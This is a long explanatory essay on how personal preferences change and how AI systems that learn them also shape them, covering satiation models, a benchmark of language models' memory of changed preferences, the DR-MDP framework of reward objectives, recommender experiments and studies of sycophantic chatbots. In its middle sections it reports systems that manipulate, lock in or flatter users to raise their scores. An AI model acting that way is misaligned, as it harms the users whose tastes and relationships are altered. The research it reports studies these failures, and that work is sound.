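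Leqi and colleagues prove that choosing the best item at each moment is optimal when all the items are equally good and the user tires of them equally fast. The system then rotates through the items. So a shopper who keeps switching between similar brands may still have stable tastes.

Satiation can't be observed directly, and people tire of different things at different speeds. Leqi and colleagues' algorithm learns these speeds by first giving a person each item repeatedly, so it has to bore her in the process. It also assumes that rest restores her enjoyment to the same b every time. This assumption fails for someone who has permanently lost interest in a song, and for someone like Ruth, whose enjoyment of coffee grows the more she drinks.

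### Whether language models notice a change

An assistant built on a language model often uses none of these formulas and has to work out what the user wants now from past conversations. Li and colleagues tested this ability with HorizonBench, whose November 2026 version contains 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users. Each user has six months of conversations written by language models, about 4,300 turns on average. Some of the users' preferences change after major events, at a rate based on the survey of 160 people. The user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preference at that point.

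In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes to be supported with stories. After several upheavals, including a fire at her restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. When she asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate, the correct answer is a three-step plan, and one of the four wrong answers is an inspiring story.

The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. When a preference had changed and a model answered wrongly, it chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time on average. All 25 models exceeded the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong answers.

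The excess is small and comes mainly from questions that OpenAI's o3 generated, where the figure was 38.2%. On questions from the other two generators, the figures were 25.7% and 24.6%, about what evenly spread errors would produce. The models were only 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so failing to notice changes can explain only a small part of their errors.

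The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the conversations, which left 9.4% of the candidates. This removed questions that a model could answer from common sense, but it also selected for questions whose correct answer looks unlikely. With a looser filter, average accuracy was 11.9 points higher.

In a smaller but more informative test on 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations. The models scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full record, so the length of the record was not the main problem. Li and colleagues then added one sentence in which the user stated the change, and accuracy rose by 22 and 11 points. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well, so the models were not simply matching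 words.

Annotators could usually infer the changes from the events. When they saw the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event, a majority of three annotators picked the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases. But real people may react to a fire or a promotion less predictably than these invented users.

Data on real users suggest that lasting interests are more common than fading ones. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) draws on a million records of what people engaged with and finds that 77% of the preferences it traces grew stronger through repeated engagement, while 13% faded. These figures measure engagement, which may not reflect enjoyment. In the paper's tests, language models brought up expired interests, such as a cruise the user was no longer planning.

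### Agents that ask and accept corrections

Since a stated change helps so much, an agent could try to get the user to state it. The agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* keeps notes on each user. If the notes don't settle a request, it asks a question before acting, and if the user objects afterwards, it revises the notes. The researchers tested it on household tasks with 40 simulated users, whose usual preferences had exceptions, such as black coffee normally but herbal tea when drowsy. After the agent had learned these preferences, the researchers changed them and gave it a chance to adapt. They then measured how often it succeeded on new tasks without any help:

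| Agent | After learning the first preferences | After adapting to the change |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps no notes | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Only asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Only accepts corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the agent that only asked questions did worse than the one with no notes. Once it had a clear note about someone's favourite drink, it did not ask again, so it never corrected the note when the preference changed. The agents that accepted corrections recovered almost completely.

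In theory, an agent that learns from its first mistake after each change will make only about one mistake per change. This assumes that the user always objects and explains what she wants, as the simulated users did. Real people often drink the wrong coffee without complaining. The simulated preferences also changed all at once, while a taste for less salt takes weeks to develop.

Corrections can help an agent avoid mistaking a mood for a new taste, provided it records when they apply. If a user who normally likes cola says she prefers tea when she is sleepy, the agent should note that preference with its condition and keep the note about cola. If it wrote only that she now prefers tea, it would bring her tea even when she isn't sleepy.

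### Changed minds and inconsistent answers

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists distinguishing passing preferences from lasting ones as an open problem in personalisation. The best evidence on how hard this is comes from moral judgements. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts about a patient, such as the number of dependent children and years on the waiting list. People made 60 choices per session. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the facts and the patients reordered so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

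On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when some facts favored one option and some favored the other. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were.

They then sorted people by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median:

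| Answers | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied increasingly on the facts they found most important |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They also simplified, from a more complicated starting point |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept weighing many facts in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept changing how much each fact counted |

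These differences affected how well a system could predict people's choices. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Predictions for the least stable group also got worse as more questions passed after training, and this trend was significant for three of the four training sessions.

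Even with repeated answers, it is unclear why people's choices change. People who came to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what they cared about, or may have been tired. A system should follow their later answers in the first case, but should probably prefer the earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle this and that researchers also need to learn people's reasons.

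The figures may not apply to tastes, but the design would still be useful. A system could ask someone to choose between coffee and tea twice on the same day and again three months later. Disagreement between the same-day answers would show how noisy they are, and any additional disagreement after three months would be evidence of change. A Kalman filter requires estimates of both noise and change. The causes of change probably vary for tastes too. If so, a single discount rate for all users will be too fast for some and too slow for others.

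Tastes differ from moral judgements in several ways. Drinking coffee can change how much someone wants the next cup, so a system that repeats a tasting too soon will measure satiation as well as noise. Someone who changes her mind about who should get a kidney usually thinks her earlier answer was mistaken, but someone who goes off coffee need not think she was wrong to like it, so there is less reason to treat her later taste as an improvement. Keswani and colleagues add that the stakes are lower for tastes, since a system with an outdated idea of someone's taste in films will only make her enjoy its choices less.

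### Whether to serve the current taste

Even if a system overcame all these difficulties and always knew exactly what a person currently liked, it would still have to decide whether to give it to her. Son and colleagues make this decision when they fit the reward at the latest date, because they treat present preferences as the most important. That is a reasonable default, but it doesn't follow from the data.

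The people on the year-long low-sodium diet came to prefer less than half as much salt in their soup as before. A cooking assistant that tracked their tastes perfectly and always cooked to match them would have kept the soup as salty as it was on the first day, because nothing would have changed their tastes.

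## When the system that learns a taste also forms it

A cooking assistant that tries to follow a woman's taste also affects that taste, whether it keeps her soup salty or slowly cuts the salt. Someone therefore has to decide which of her possible tastes to judge the cooking by.

### Reward functions that a system can change

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a series of decisions. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, a transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, by adding a reward parameter θ. It stands for everything about a person that affects how she would rate an action, including her tastes, beliefs and mood. A DR-MDP has five parts:

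- the states s, such as what is in the kitchen
- the actions a, such as which dish to cook
- the values of θ that the person could come to have
- a transition rule, which gives the probabilities of the next state and the next θ from the current state, the current θ and the action
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ, where s′ is the next state

Since the transition rule covers θ, the system's actions can change the person's θ. Each R_θ can rate any step, including those where the person has a different θ. If a woman refuses coffee at twenty because she dislikes it and drinks it at thirty, her R_θ at either age can rate both cups.

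A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For any θ, the best policy is the one with the highest total when R_θ scores every step. If no single policy is best for every θ the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. Deciding what the system should do then requires first deciding whose ratings count.

Their main example is Bob, whose feed can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being left alone at 10 and a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who rates conspiracy theories at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the feed then leaves him alone, he returns to his original ratings. The best policy by those original ratings is never to show him a conspiracy theory, even when he is a believer, while the best policy by the believer's ratings is always to show him one.

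One could try to settle this by scoring each step by how Bob feels at the time and adding up the scores. The first conspiracy theory then scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Over two steps, converting him totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. A system that maximises this sum will convert Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead, although he would have hated the idea at the start.

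A defender of the sum could say that −100 is too small, because Bob should object more strongly to years of false belief than to an afternoon of it. Carroll and colleagues reply that if the original Bob may raise his numbers to win, the Bob who holds the false belief may do the same, and neither has a reason to stop raising them.

### A dish that takes three servings to like

Suppose an assistant cooks a woman's dinner and can make a familiar dish, which is always worth 1 to her, or a new one. The new dish is worth −2 for the first three servings and 3 from then on, because by then she has acquired the taste. Over ten dinners, the assistant could make the same dish every time, with these totals:

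| Whose taste scores the dinners | Familiar dish | New dish |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at each dinner | 10 | 3 × (−2) + 7 × 3 = 15 |
| Hers at the start | 10 | 10 × (−2) = −20 |
| Hers after acquiring the taste | 10 | 10 × 3 = 30 |

The new dish comes out ahead by 5 if we score each dinner as she experiences it, but behind by 30 if we score them all by her initial taste. As in Bob's case, it is unclear which standard should count, but the stakes are lower and most people would probably want her to try the new dish.

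The total of 15 depends on an assumption that her choices can't confirm. The noisy-choice model uses only differences between rewards, so her choices show only that the new dish started 3 points behind the familiar one and ended 2 points ahead. Suppose acquiring the taste also made her fussier, so the familiar dish fell to 0 and the new one rose only to 2. She would choose as before, but the ten new dinners would now total −6 + 14 = 8, which is less than the 10 from never starting. To tell these cases apart, the assistant would need ratings from before and after she acquired the taste, and would have to assume that she used the rating scale the same way both times.

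The total of −20 is also open to doubt. It is correct only if, at the start, she judges every future serving by her present dislike, but she might be glad to become someone who enjoys the dish. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent a wish to change only indirectly, through ratings of the system's actions.

### The same numbers for olives and gambling

The new dish could be olives. The same numbers could apply to a gambling game on her phone that confuses her and costs her money for the first three evenings, then becomes the best part of her day. The familiar option, worth 1, could be a crossword. Many people would be happy for an assistant to help her learn to like olives but would object if it did the same for gambling.

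Carroll and colleagues make this point by applying Bob's numbers to a different case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. The two problems are mathematically identical, but nudging Diana seems much easier to defend than converting Bob, even if it is a little paternalistic. If the right answers differ, no rule based only on the states, rewards and transitions can give both. A single assistant that chose both the woman's dinners and her evening games would face the same difficulty.

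The numbers leave out facts such as the rent money she loses, and adding her losses to the model would separate gambling from olives. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on an incomplete description, but doubt that anyone could supply every relevant fact for a system that handles thousands of tastes. The 3 for gambling may also be a measurement error. If the assistant inferred it from how often she plays, it may reflect how much she wants to gamble more than how much she likes it. But some people do enjoy gambling, and a perfect measure of their pleasure would give the same numbers.

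### Eight ways to score ten dinners

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each specifying whose ratings count. The table applies them to the new dish, on the assumption that without the assistant's influence she would eat the familiar dish every night and never acquire a taste for the new one.

| Objective | What scores each dinner | Dish the assistant makes | Verdict of Carroll and colleagues |
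|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her taste at that dinner | New | Often rewards highly undesirable influence |
| Final reward | Her taste after the last dinner | New | Gives the system a free hand to influence her |
| Initial reward | Her taste at the start | Familiar | Tends to lock in the first taste, and can make her very unhappy later |
| Natural shifts reward | The taste she would have had by then without the assistant | Familiar | Gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still reward bad influence |
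| Constrained real-time reward | Her taste at that dinner, but the assistant must not alter how her taste develops | Familiar | May allow little more than doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Her current taste, for the next dinner only | Familiar | Makes the system less capable, and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | One taste that the designers pick as correct | Familiar if they pick her initial taste, new if they pick the acquired one | Requires a value judgement, and can still push her away from the chosen taste |
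| ParetoUD | Every taste she could come to have | Familiar | May allow only inaction |

Final reward, which scores every dinner by the taste she ends up with, favours influence most strongly. Suppose there are only three dinners, and the assistant serves the new dish at all of them. It gives her −2 each time, so she would have been better off with the familiar dish. But the third serving completes the change in her taste, and by her new taste each dinner is worth 3. The assistant therefore records a total of 9, even though she disliked all three dinners when she ate them.

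Real-time reward can also recommend something the person never prefers. Suppose a woman would rather have each course of a meal without wine, whether she is sober or tipsy, but a glass of wine makes her rate the next course higher. Sober, she rates a course at 5 without wine and 0 with it. Tipsy, she rates it at 25 without wine and 20 with it. Four courses without wine total 20. Wine with the first three gives 0, 20, 20 and then 25 for the last course, or 65 in all. The system therefore recommends wine with the first three courses, because it treats ratings from her two moods as if they were on one scale. Carroll and colleagues give an example with the same numbers and conclude that the system should respect what both versions of the person agree on.

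ParetoUD, one of the two objectives that Carroll and colleagues devised, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every taste the person could come to have. They call this unambiguous desirability, the "UD" in the name. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy could improve on for one taste without being worse for another. If the new dish were worth 1.5 from the first serving and 3 later, it would beat the familiar dish under both tastes and the assistant would serve it. But in the original example, every new serving is worth 3 points less than the familiar dish under her initial taste, so the assistant could not serve even one. ParetoUD therefore lets a system deepen a liking that she already has, but rules out tastes that begin with unpleasant servings, as olives and black coffee do for many people.

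Existing training methods resemble some of these objectives, although Carroll and colleagues stress that the matches depend on simplifying assumptions. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks roughly follows real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. RLHF resembles final reward, because people judge a clip or an answer after they have seen all of it, when any flattery in it may already have influenced them. If a whole answer is treated as one step, RLHF looks more like myopic reward.

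### Lock-in

Scoring everything by the person's initial taste means the system gains nothing by making her easier to please, but it risks reward lock-in, where a system keeps a person at one set of preferences that she might otherwise have left. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him. If he somehow returns to his old self, it will convert him again, because it still scores every step by his ratings as a believer.

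Carroll and colleagues also describe lock-in with a game in which a human and a robot make soup together, and doing a task makes the human enjoy it more. She can carry onions to the pot or plates to the counter. Her enjoyment of carrying onions is a number θ between 0 and 1, and her enjoyment of carrying plates is 1 − θ. Each onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0. If she starts at θ = 0, she reaches 0.5 after one onion and 0.75 after two.

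Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves onions can enjoy herself more often than one who loves plates. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has a reason to block the plates until the player switches to onions. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to block her way when she is about to pick up an onion, because she might acquire a taste that scores zero under her initial preferences.

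The same could happen with dinner. Suppose the woman cooks for herself on 15 nights a month and the assistant cooks on the rest. If she acquired the taste for olives, she would cook with them on her own nights, and each of those dinners would score 3 points lower than before by her initial taste. An assistant that maximises initial reward would count this as a loss of 45 points a month and could avoid it by leaving olives off the shopping list.

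Retraining the assistant every few months might not help. If it has kept her away from olives, she will still say she dislikes them, and the new data will match the old. A static model fitted early in someone's life could therefore appear increasingly accurate because the system built on it prevents the change that would prove it wrong.

Optimizing for initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

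### How far ahead the system plans

Under real-time reward, the new dish earns more than the familiar one only if enough dinners remain. After n dinners it has earned −6 + 3(n − 3), against n for the familiar dish, so it is behind by 1 after seven dinners and ahead by 1 after eight. If the taste took 30 servings to acquire, the new dish would not pull ahead until the 76th dinner. A system that plans a week ahead would never start on olives, but one that plans a year ahead might persist through a month of disliked dinners.

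Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple class of problems, in which the person has two possible reward functions and the change from one to the other is predictable and permanent. If the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average without it, a real-time system with a long enough horizon will always cause the change. Most acquired tastes add to what a person can enjoy, so this condition is probably easy to meet.

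A short horizon limits this kind of influence but encourages clickbait, because a system that looks only one step ahead counts the click and ignores the later loss of users' trust in its recommendations. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could let a recommender find slower strategies, such as building a compulsive habit. It is also hard to choose a horizon short enough to keep a recommender from cultivating a taste for gambling but long enough to let it cultivate one for jazz, which many people don't enjoy for the first few hours.

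It may not be clear how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked each video by how much it was predicted to increase the whole session's watch time. The recommender considered one choice at a time, so it looked myopic. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as one that plans for the long term.

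### Recommenders: changed menus and changed tastes

For years, most of the evidence that recommenders shift preferences came from simulations. In a 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a model had to infer simulated users' preferences, and how they changed, from the users' histories. Such work can show what an objective would reward if people changed as assumed, but not whether they do. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users, each run by a language model, saw only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages of recommendations, they tended to rate films in those genres higher and very different films lower. *SimUSER* describes this as a successful imitation of the exposure effect and calls for more validation. The result is weak evidence about people, because a language model may have learned from its training text that people come to like what they see often.

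Experiments with real users have to distinguish a change in taste from a change in what food is available. If an assistant fills a woman's fridge with olives, she may eat more of them only because they are there. To find out whether her taste has changed, researchers would have to offer the same choice of food to her and to someone whose fridge had no olives, then compare what they ate and how much they enjoyed it. The Dutch sweetness trial did this with tastings and test breakfasts. It found no detectable difference between its groups in how much they liked sweet samples or in the share of sweet food they chose.

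*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports an experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, the researchers replaced some titles on each group's screens with titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows. This measures how recommendations affect viewing while they are on screen. To measure whether tastes changed, one would return everyone to the same recommendations and see whether the group that had been recommended more unscripted shows still preferred them.

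*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues randomly gave active X users either the platform's curated feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. The curated feed favoured conservative content and political activists over traditional news outlets. Users who saw it began to follow conservative activists, and those who later switched to the chronological feed still followed them.

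This may not be an acquired taste, because a followed account keeps appearing in the feed until the user removes it. Someone who followed an activist in the second week would keep seeing his posts even if her interest in politics had never changed. She might also have always liked such accounts and needed the curated feed only to find them. Choosing to follow an account is some evidence of interest, but seeing its posts later is mainly evidence that people seldom unfollow accounts.

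In other cases the recommender's record of the user changes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, and the recommender learned from this and rearranged their feeds. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The researchers argue that persuasion or novelty alone can't explain this result, based on the pattern of changes, including which categories gained space in the feed. A brief change in behaviour can therefore have lasting effects through the recommender's record, even if the person's tastes return to normal the next day.

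Averages can also hide such changes. The experiment in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) replaced users' personalised feeds with a random mix of posts from the whole library. The share of toxic posts fell for the three-fifths of users who had previously seen the most and rose for the other two-fifths. If exposure does form tastes, this intervention might weaken a taste for toxic posts in some people and create one in others, with little effect on the average.

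These experiments are good evidence that recommenders change what people see and do, sometimes for weeks after an intervention ends, but much weaker evidence that recommenders change what people enjoy.

### Flattering chatbots

Chatbot studies more often ask people directly about their experience. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports two studies that compared a sycophantic chatbot, which readily affirmed people's views, with a non-sycophantic one. People who had the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. This shows that people like flattery, but not that they had acquired a taste for it, because they were reacting to a single exchange.

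Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in the United States. All the chatbots used GPT-4o. The sycophantic version agreed with and supported the user, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides.

In the first study, 228 people said what support they wanted when they needed advice. They valued emotional support (d = 0.77) and validation (d = 0.64) much more from someone close to them than from a chatbot, but there was no detectable difference for practical information. In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and validation (d = 0.73), but not for information. The sycophantic chatbot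 thus supplied the kinds of support that people in the first study said they mainly wanted from friends and family.

After a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people in the third study (n = 592) expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (d = 0.18). They were also more inclined to feel they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26).

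The fourth study provides the best evidence on acquired taste. Over three weeks, 1,364 people had either 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. The topics involved choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that flattery could do harm. People in every group still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. But on a seven-point scale, the gap between friends and the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (d = 0.19).

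That difference appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like an immediate reaction to flattery than a taste that grew with exposure. Over the three weeks, people did feel increasingly understood by both versions of the chatbot. This feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version, although neither version had any memory of earlier conversations. People's mood after each conversation stayed flat or declined slightly. In Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm chatbots, by contrast, people felt less understood over time, so the increase in feeling understood may depend on the kind of chatbot or the topics.

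The study also found that people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one (d = 0.20). They did not spend detectably less time with other people. Lower satisfaction with about the same amount of company is better evidence of a changed taste than anything in the feed experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People's ratings of how understood they felt by others and by the chatbot differed by 0.56 points with the neutral version and only 0.13 with the sycophantic one.

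But the effect is small. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of the neutral group were more satisfied than the average person in the sycophantic group. Satisfaction was also an exploratory, self-reported measure. The conversations might have made people think worse of particular friends, although a separate study of 1,099 people found no increase in blame after one conversation. A follow-up a few months later would show whether satisfaction recovers once the flattery stops.

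In the fifth study, 500 people had three short exchanges with each of the three chatbots, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. These people had not taken part in the three-week study, so the result shows what people prefer after a brief trial rather than a taste acquired over time. Offering the three-week participants the same choice before and after their study would have tested directly for an acquired taste.

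### Parents, teachers and restaurants

People have always formed each other's tastes. Parents serve vegetables their children dislike, music teachers assign Bach to pupils who would rather play something else, and restaurants offer unfamiliar dishes. Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions shape preferences on purpose. Moral education tries to make children want to be fair, and public health campaigns try to make people want to quit smoking. If all this is acceptable, it's hard to object to an assistant merely because it changes what someone likes.

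An assistant could not avoid all influence either. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with what would have happened if the system had done nothing, but doing nothing is not an option for a feed that has to show something or a cook who has to make dinner. Serving a woman the same familiar dish every night also influences her taste, by keeping it from changing. The profit motive for shaping tastes is not new, since a restaurant that gets its customers hooked on its chilli sauce will sell more of it. The question of which kinds of influence are legitimate applies to parents and restaurants as much as to software.

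An AI assistant can fit its influence to one person more closely than a restaurant can. A restaurant offers much the same menu to everyone and learns from what sells. An assistant can suggest a dish to one woman, measure her response that evening, and adjust the next dinner, and it can keep doing this for years. Its influence can also be unintended. A parent who serves broccoli can usually explain why, but a system that maximises clicks or ratings may cultivate whichever taste scores best, even if no engineer ever thought about that taste.

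A parent who shapes a child's tastes can judge the result by more than the child's enthusiasm, such as the child's health or a grandparent's opinion. A system that learns only from ratings has no other evidence. If it gives a woman a taste for olives or for flattery, it will treat her higher ratings as proof that it has served her well.

The system may also control more of the alternatives. A diner who dislikes her first plate of olives can order something else or go to another restaurant, so the restaurant has to persuade her to come back for the second and third. An assistant that plans all her meals can plan olives again for the next evening.

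## Tests for telling an endorsed taste from a merely acquired one

An assistant that plans a woman's meals could teach her to love olives or very salty soup, and she might then rate either one highly. On Aristotle's account of pleasure, the assistant's designers would be wrong to serve only the tastes she was born with in order to avoid judging such changes. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that a good upbringing teaches a child to take pleasure and pain in the right things. In his view, a temperate person enjoys going without bodily pleasures, and someone who goes without but resents it is intemperate. People acquire such dispositions by practice, and Aristotle thinks the habits they form when young make all the difference.

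Habit can also produce strange or harmful pleasures. In *Book 7*, Aristotle notes that things which aren't pleasant by nature can become pleasant through habit, such as gnawing one's nails and eating earth. So the fact that a taste was acquired counts neither for nor against it. Edmund Burke was stricter. According to *Acquired Taste*, he accepted in 1759 that people come to like tobacco, opium and garlic, but he took natural likings as the true standard. That standard would put coffee in the same class as cigarettes and rank a toddler's love of sugar above an adult's love of vegetables.

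Aristotle's standard is what a person ought to enjoy, so someone has to supply a list. Many philosophers since the 1970s have looked for tests that work without one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* calls such tests content-neutral, because they concern how a person relates to her desire and leave open what the desire is for. One can check whether she approves of the desire, whether it would survive better information, what people with experience of the alternatives prefer, and how the desire came about. The first two checks are already part of the definition of an endorsed preference, and the last two help show how far to trust her approval.

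Three people will serve as examples. One is the coffee drinker who disliked coffee at twenty but now enjoys it daily, sleeps well and is glad she learned to like it. Marta has smoked since she was fifteen, craves a cigarette every hour or so and has often tried to stop. Joseph lived for fifteen years on white bread and thin soup because he could afford nothing else. He can now afford other food but still buys the same things. He is short of iron and says he is perfectly content.

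### Approval of the desire

In the 1970s, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires for things from desires about desires. If Marta wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't, the first desire is first-order and the wish is second-order. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. On his account, roughly, she governs herself if she acts on a desire she endorses in this way.

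The coffee drinker passes this test easily, but Marta fails it because she wants to lose the desire that makes her smoke. Her craving may continue whether or not she still enjoys smoking. A smoker who likes being a smoker would pass, and so does Joseph, who is content with his diet and sees nothing wrong with that.

Approving of a desire is different from being able to resist it. Heyman (2017) asks separately whether addicts can stop voluntarily and whether they want to have the desire. Scanlon explains that Frankfurt's willing addict acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug, but lacks free will because he only happens to want to act on the desire that moves him. If he stopped wanting to act on it, he would still take the drug.

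A weakness of this test is that approval can be acquired too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), the strictest accounts of this type treat the origin of a person's higher-order attitudes as irrelevant and do not require these attitudes to be rational or well informed. If a hypnotist made a man love gambling and also made him glad that he loves it, the man would pass the test. Alice, whose assistant soothed her until she approved of her bad diet, would also pass.

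People acquire disapproval as well as tastes. Suppose a woman's parents taught her that enjoying food is greedy. She likes her coffee and wishes she didn't, so her taste fails the test, though many people would say that she should examine the guilt instead. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marilyn Friedman objects to the assumption that a "true self" sits at the top of the hierarchy of desires. She thinks that desires of different orders should fit together, without the higher ones automatically taking priority. On her view, the woman could resolve the conflict by giving up the guilt and keeping the coffee.

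A defender of Frankfurt could reply that he wanted to know whether a desire is a person's own, not whether she has good grounds for approving of it. That is fair, but it makes the test better at rejecting tastes than confirming them. Marta's sustained objection to her craving is a strong reason not to satisfy it. The lack of an objection shows much less, since Joseph, the hypnotised gambler and a person who has never thought about the matter all lack one.

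Looking for objections can also interfere with enjoyment. Frankfurt (2005) warns that standing back to judge our own feelings impairs our capacity for untroubled spontaneity. A woman who had to approve of her liking for coffee before every cup would probably enjoy the coffee less.

### Information

People can approve of a desire because they don't know the facts. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind, at moments when they can affect the desire, without anyone praising or scolding her. Marta might picture a damaged lung each time she reached for a cigarette. This is a little like heartburn putting people off coffee, except that the unpleasant part is a true thought.

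When new information changes what someone wants, the change usually looks like an improvement. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes a thirsty man who no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns that it holds poison. Information can also reveal something worth wanting. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines that he has no desire for pineapple now but would love it if he tasted it. Pineapple could still be good for him even though he doesn't want it now.

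Marta's craving is a problem for Brandt. She has read every warning on every packet, and if her craving survived a hundred sessions of picturing damaged lungs, it would count as rational, although she hates having it. Peter Railton handles her case better by considering what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual self to want. An informed Marta might still crave cigarettes, but she would presumably want her actual self to be free of the craving.

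Railton's version also separates what an informed person would enjoy from what she would recommend. At thirty, the coffee drinker loves coffee and knows it took fifty unpleasant cups to learn to like it. She might still tell her twenty-year-old self not to bother, if tea was making her happy.

David Enoch questions why informed desires should have any special authority. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. But if a person's desires are what make things good for her, there seems to be no independent fact for better-informed desires to match. Sobel answers that information gives her an accurate idea of what she is choosing between. To find someone's favourite ice cream, a careful tester would have her cleanse her palate between flavours, keep her equally hungry for each flavour and vary the order. The tester doesn't need to know the right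 answer to see why these steps help.

The ice-cream test works because one spoonful has little effect on how the next one tastes. A person can't clear away a taste that took years to acquire before trying the alternative. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that full information is an unworkable standard for judging whole lives. The blogger Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. To compare several lives, a judge needs to know what each is like from the inside. If he lives them one after another, the earlier lives change how he reacts to the later ones. If he lives each with no memory of the others, he may reach a different verdict in each.

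This could happen with a drink. Ruth, for example, enjoys coffee more than tea when she drinks it daily, but less after a long break. If she spends a year on coffee and then a year on tea, she will prefer tea; if she reverses the order, she will prefer coffee. If she lives each year without remembering the other, she will end each one preferring the drink she had that year. Giving her both memories afterwards would make her aware of the disagreement but would not resolve it.

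A judge with unlimited experience may also have lost the ability to enjoy what he is judging. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limits full information removes help shape our capacity to value things. Joseph's soup tasted good partly because he was hungry and had nothing else, and someone who remembers every restaurant in the city can't taste it the way he did.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts with choices like the one between a life in the arts and a life in business. Each path would make someone a different person with different loves and hates, so it is unclear how she could compare the two beforehand. Rosati also doubts that a fully informed self would have authority over the actual person. Suppose a woman enjoys cheap wine with her friends. The self she would become after ten years of professional tasting might advise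 her to give it up, but she could reasonably ask why that self's opinion should count.

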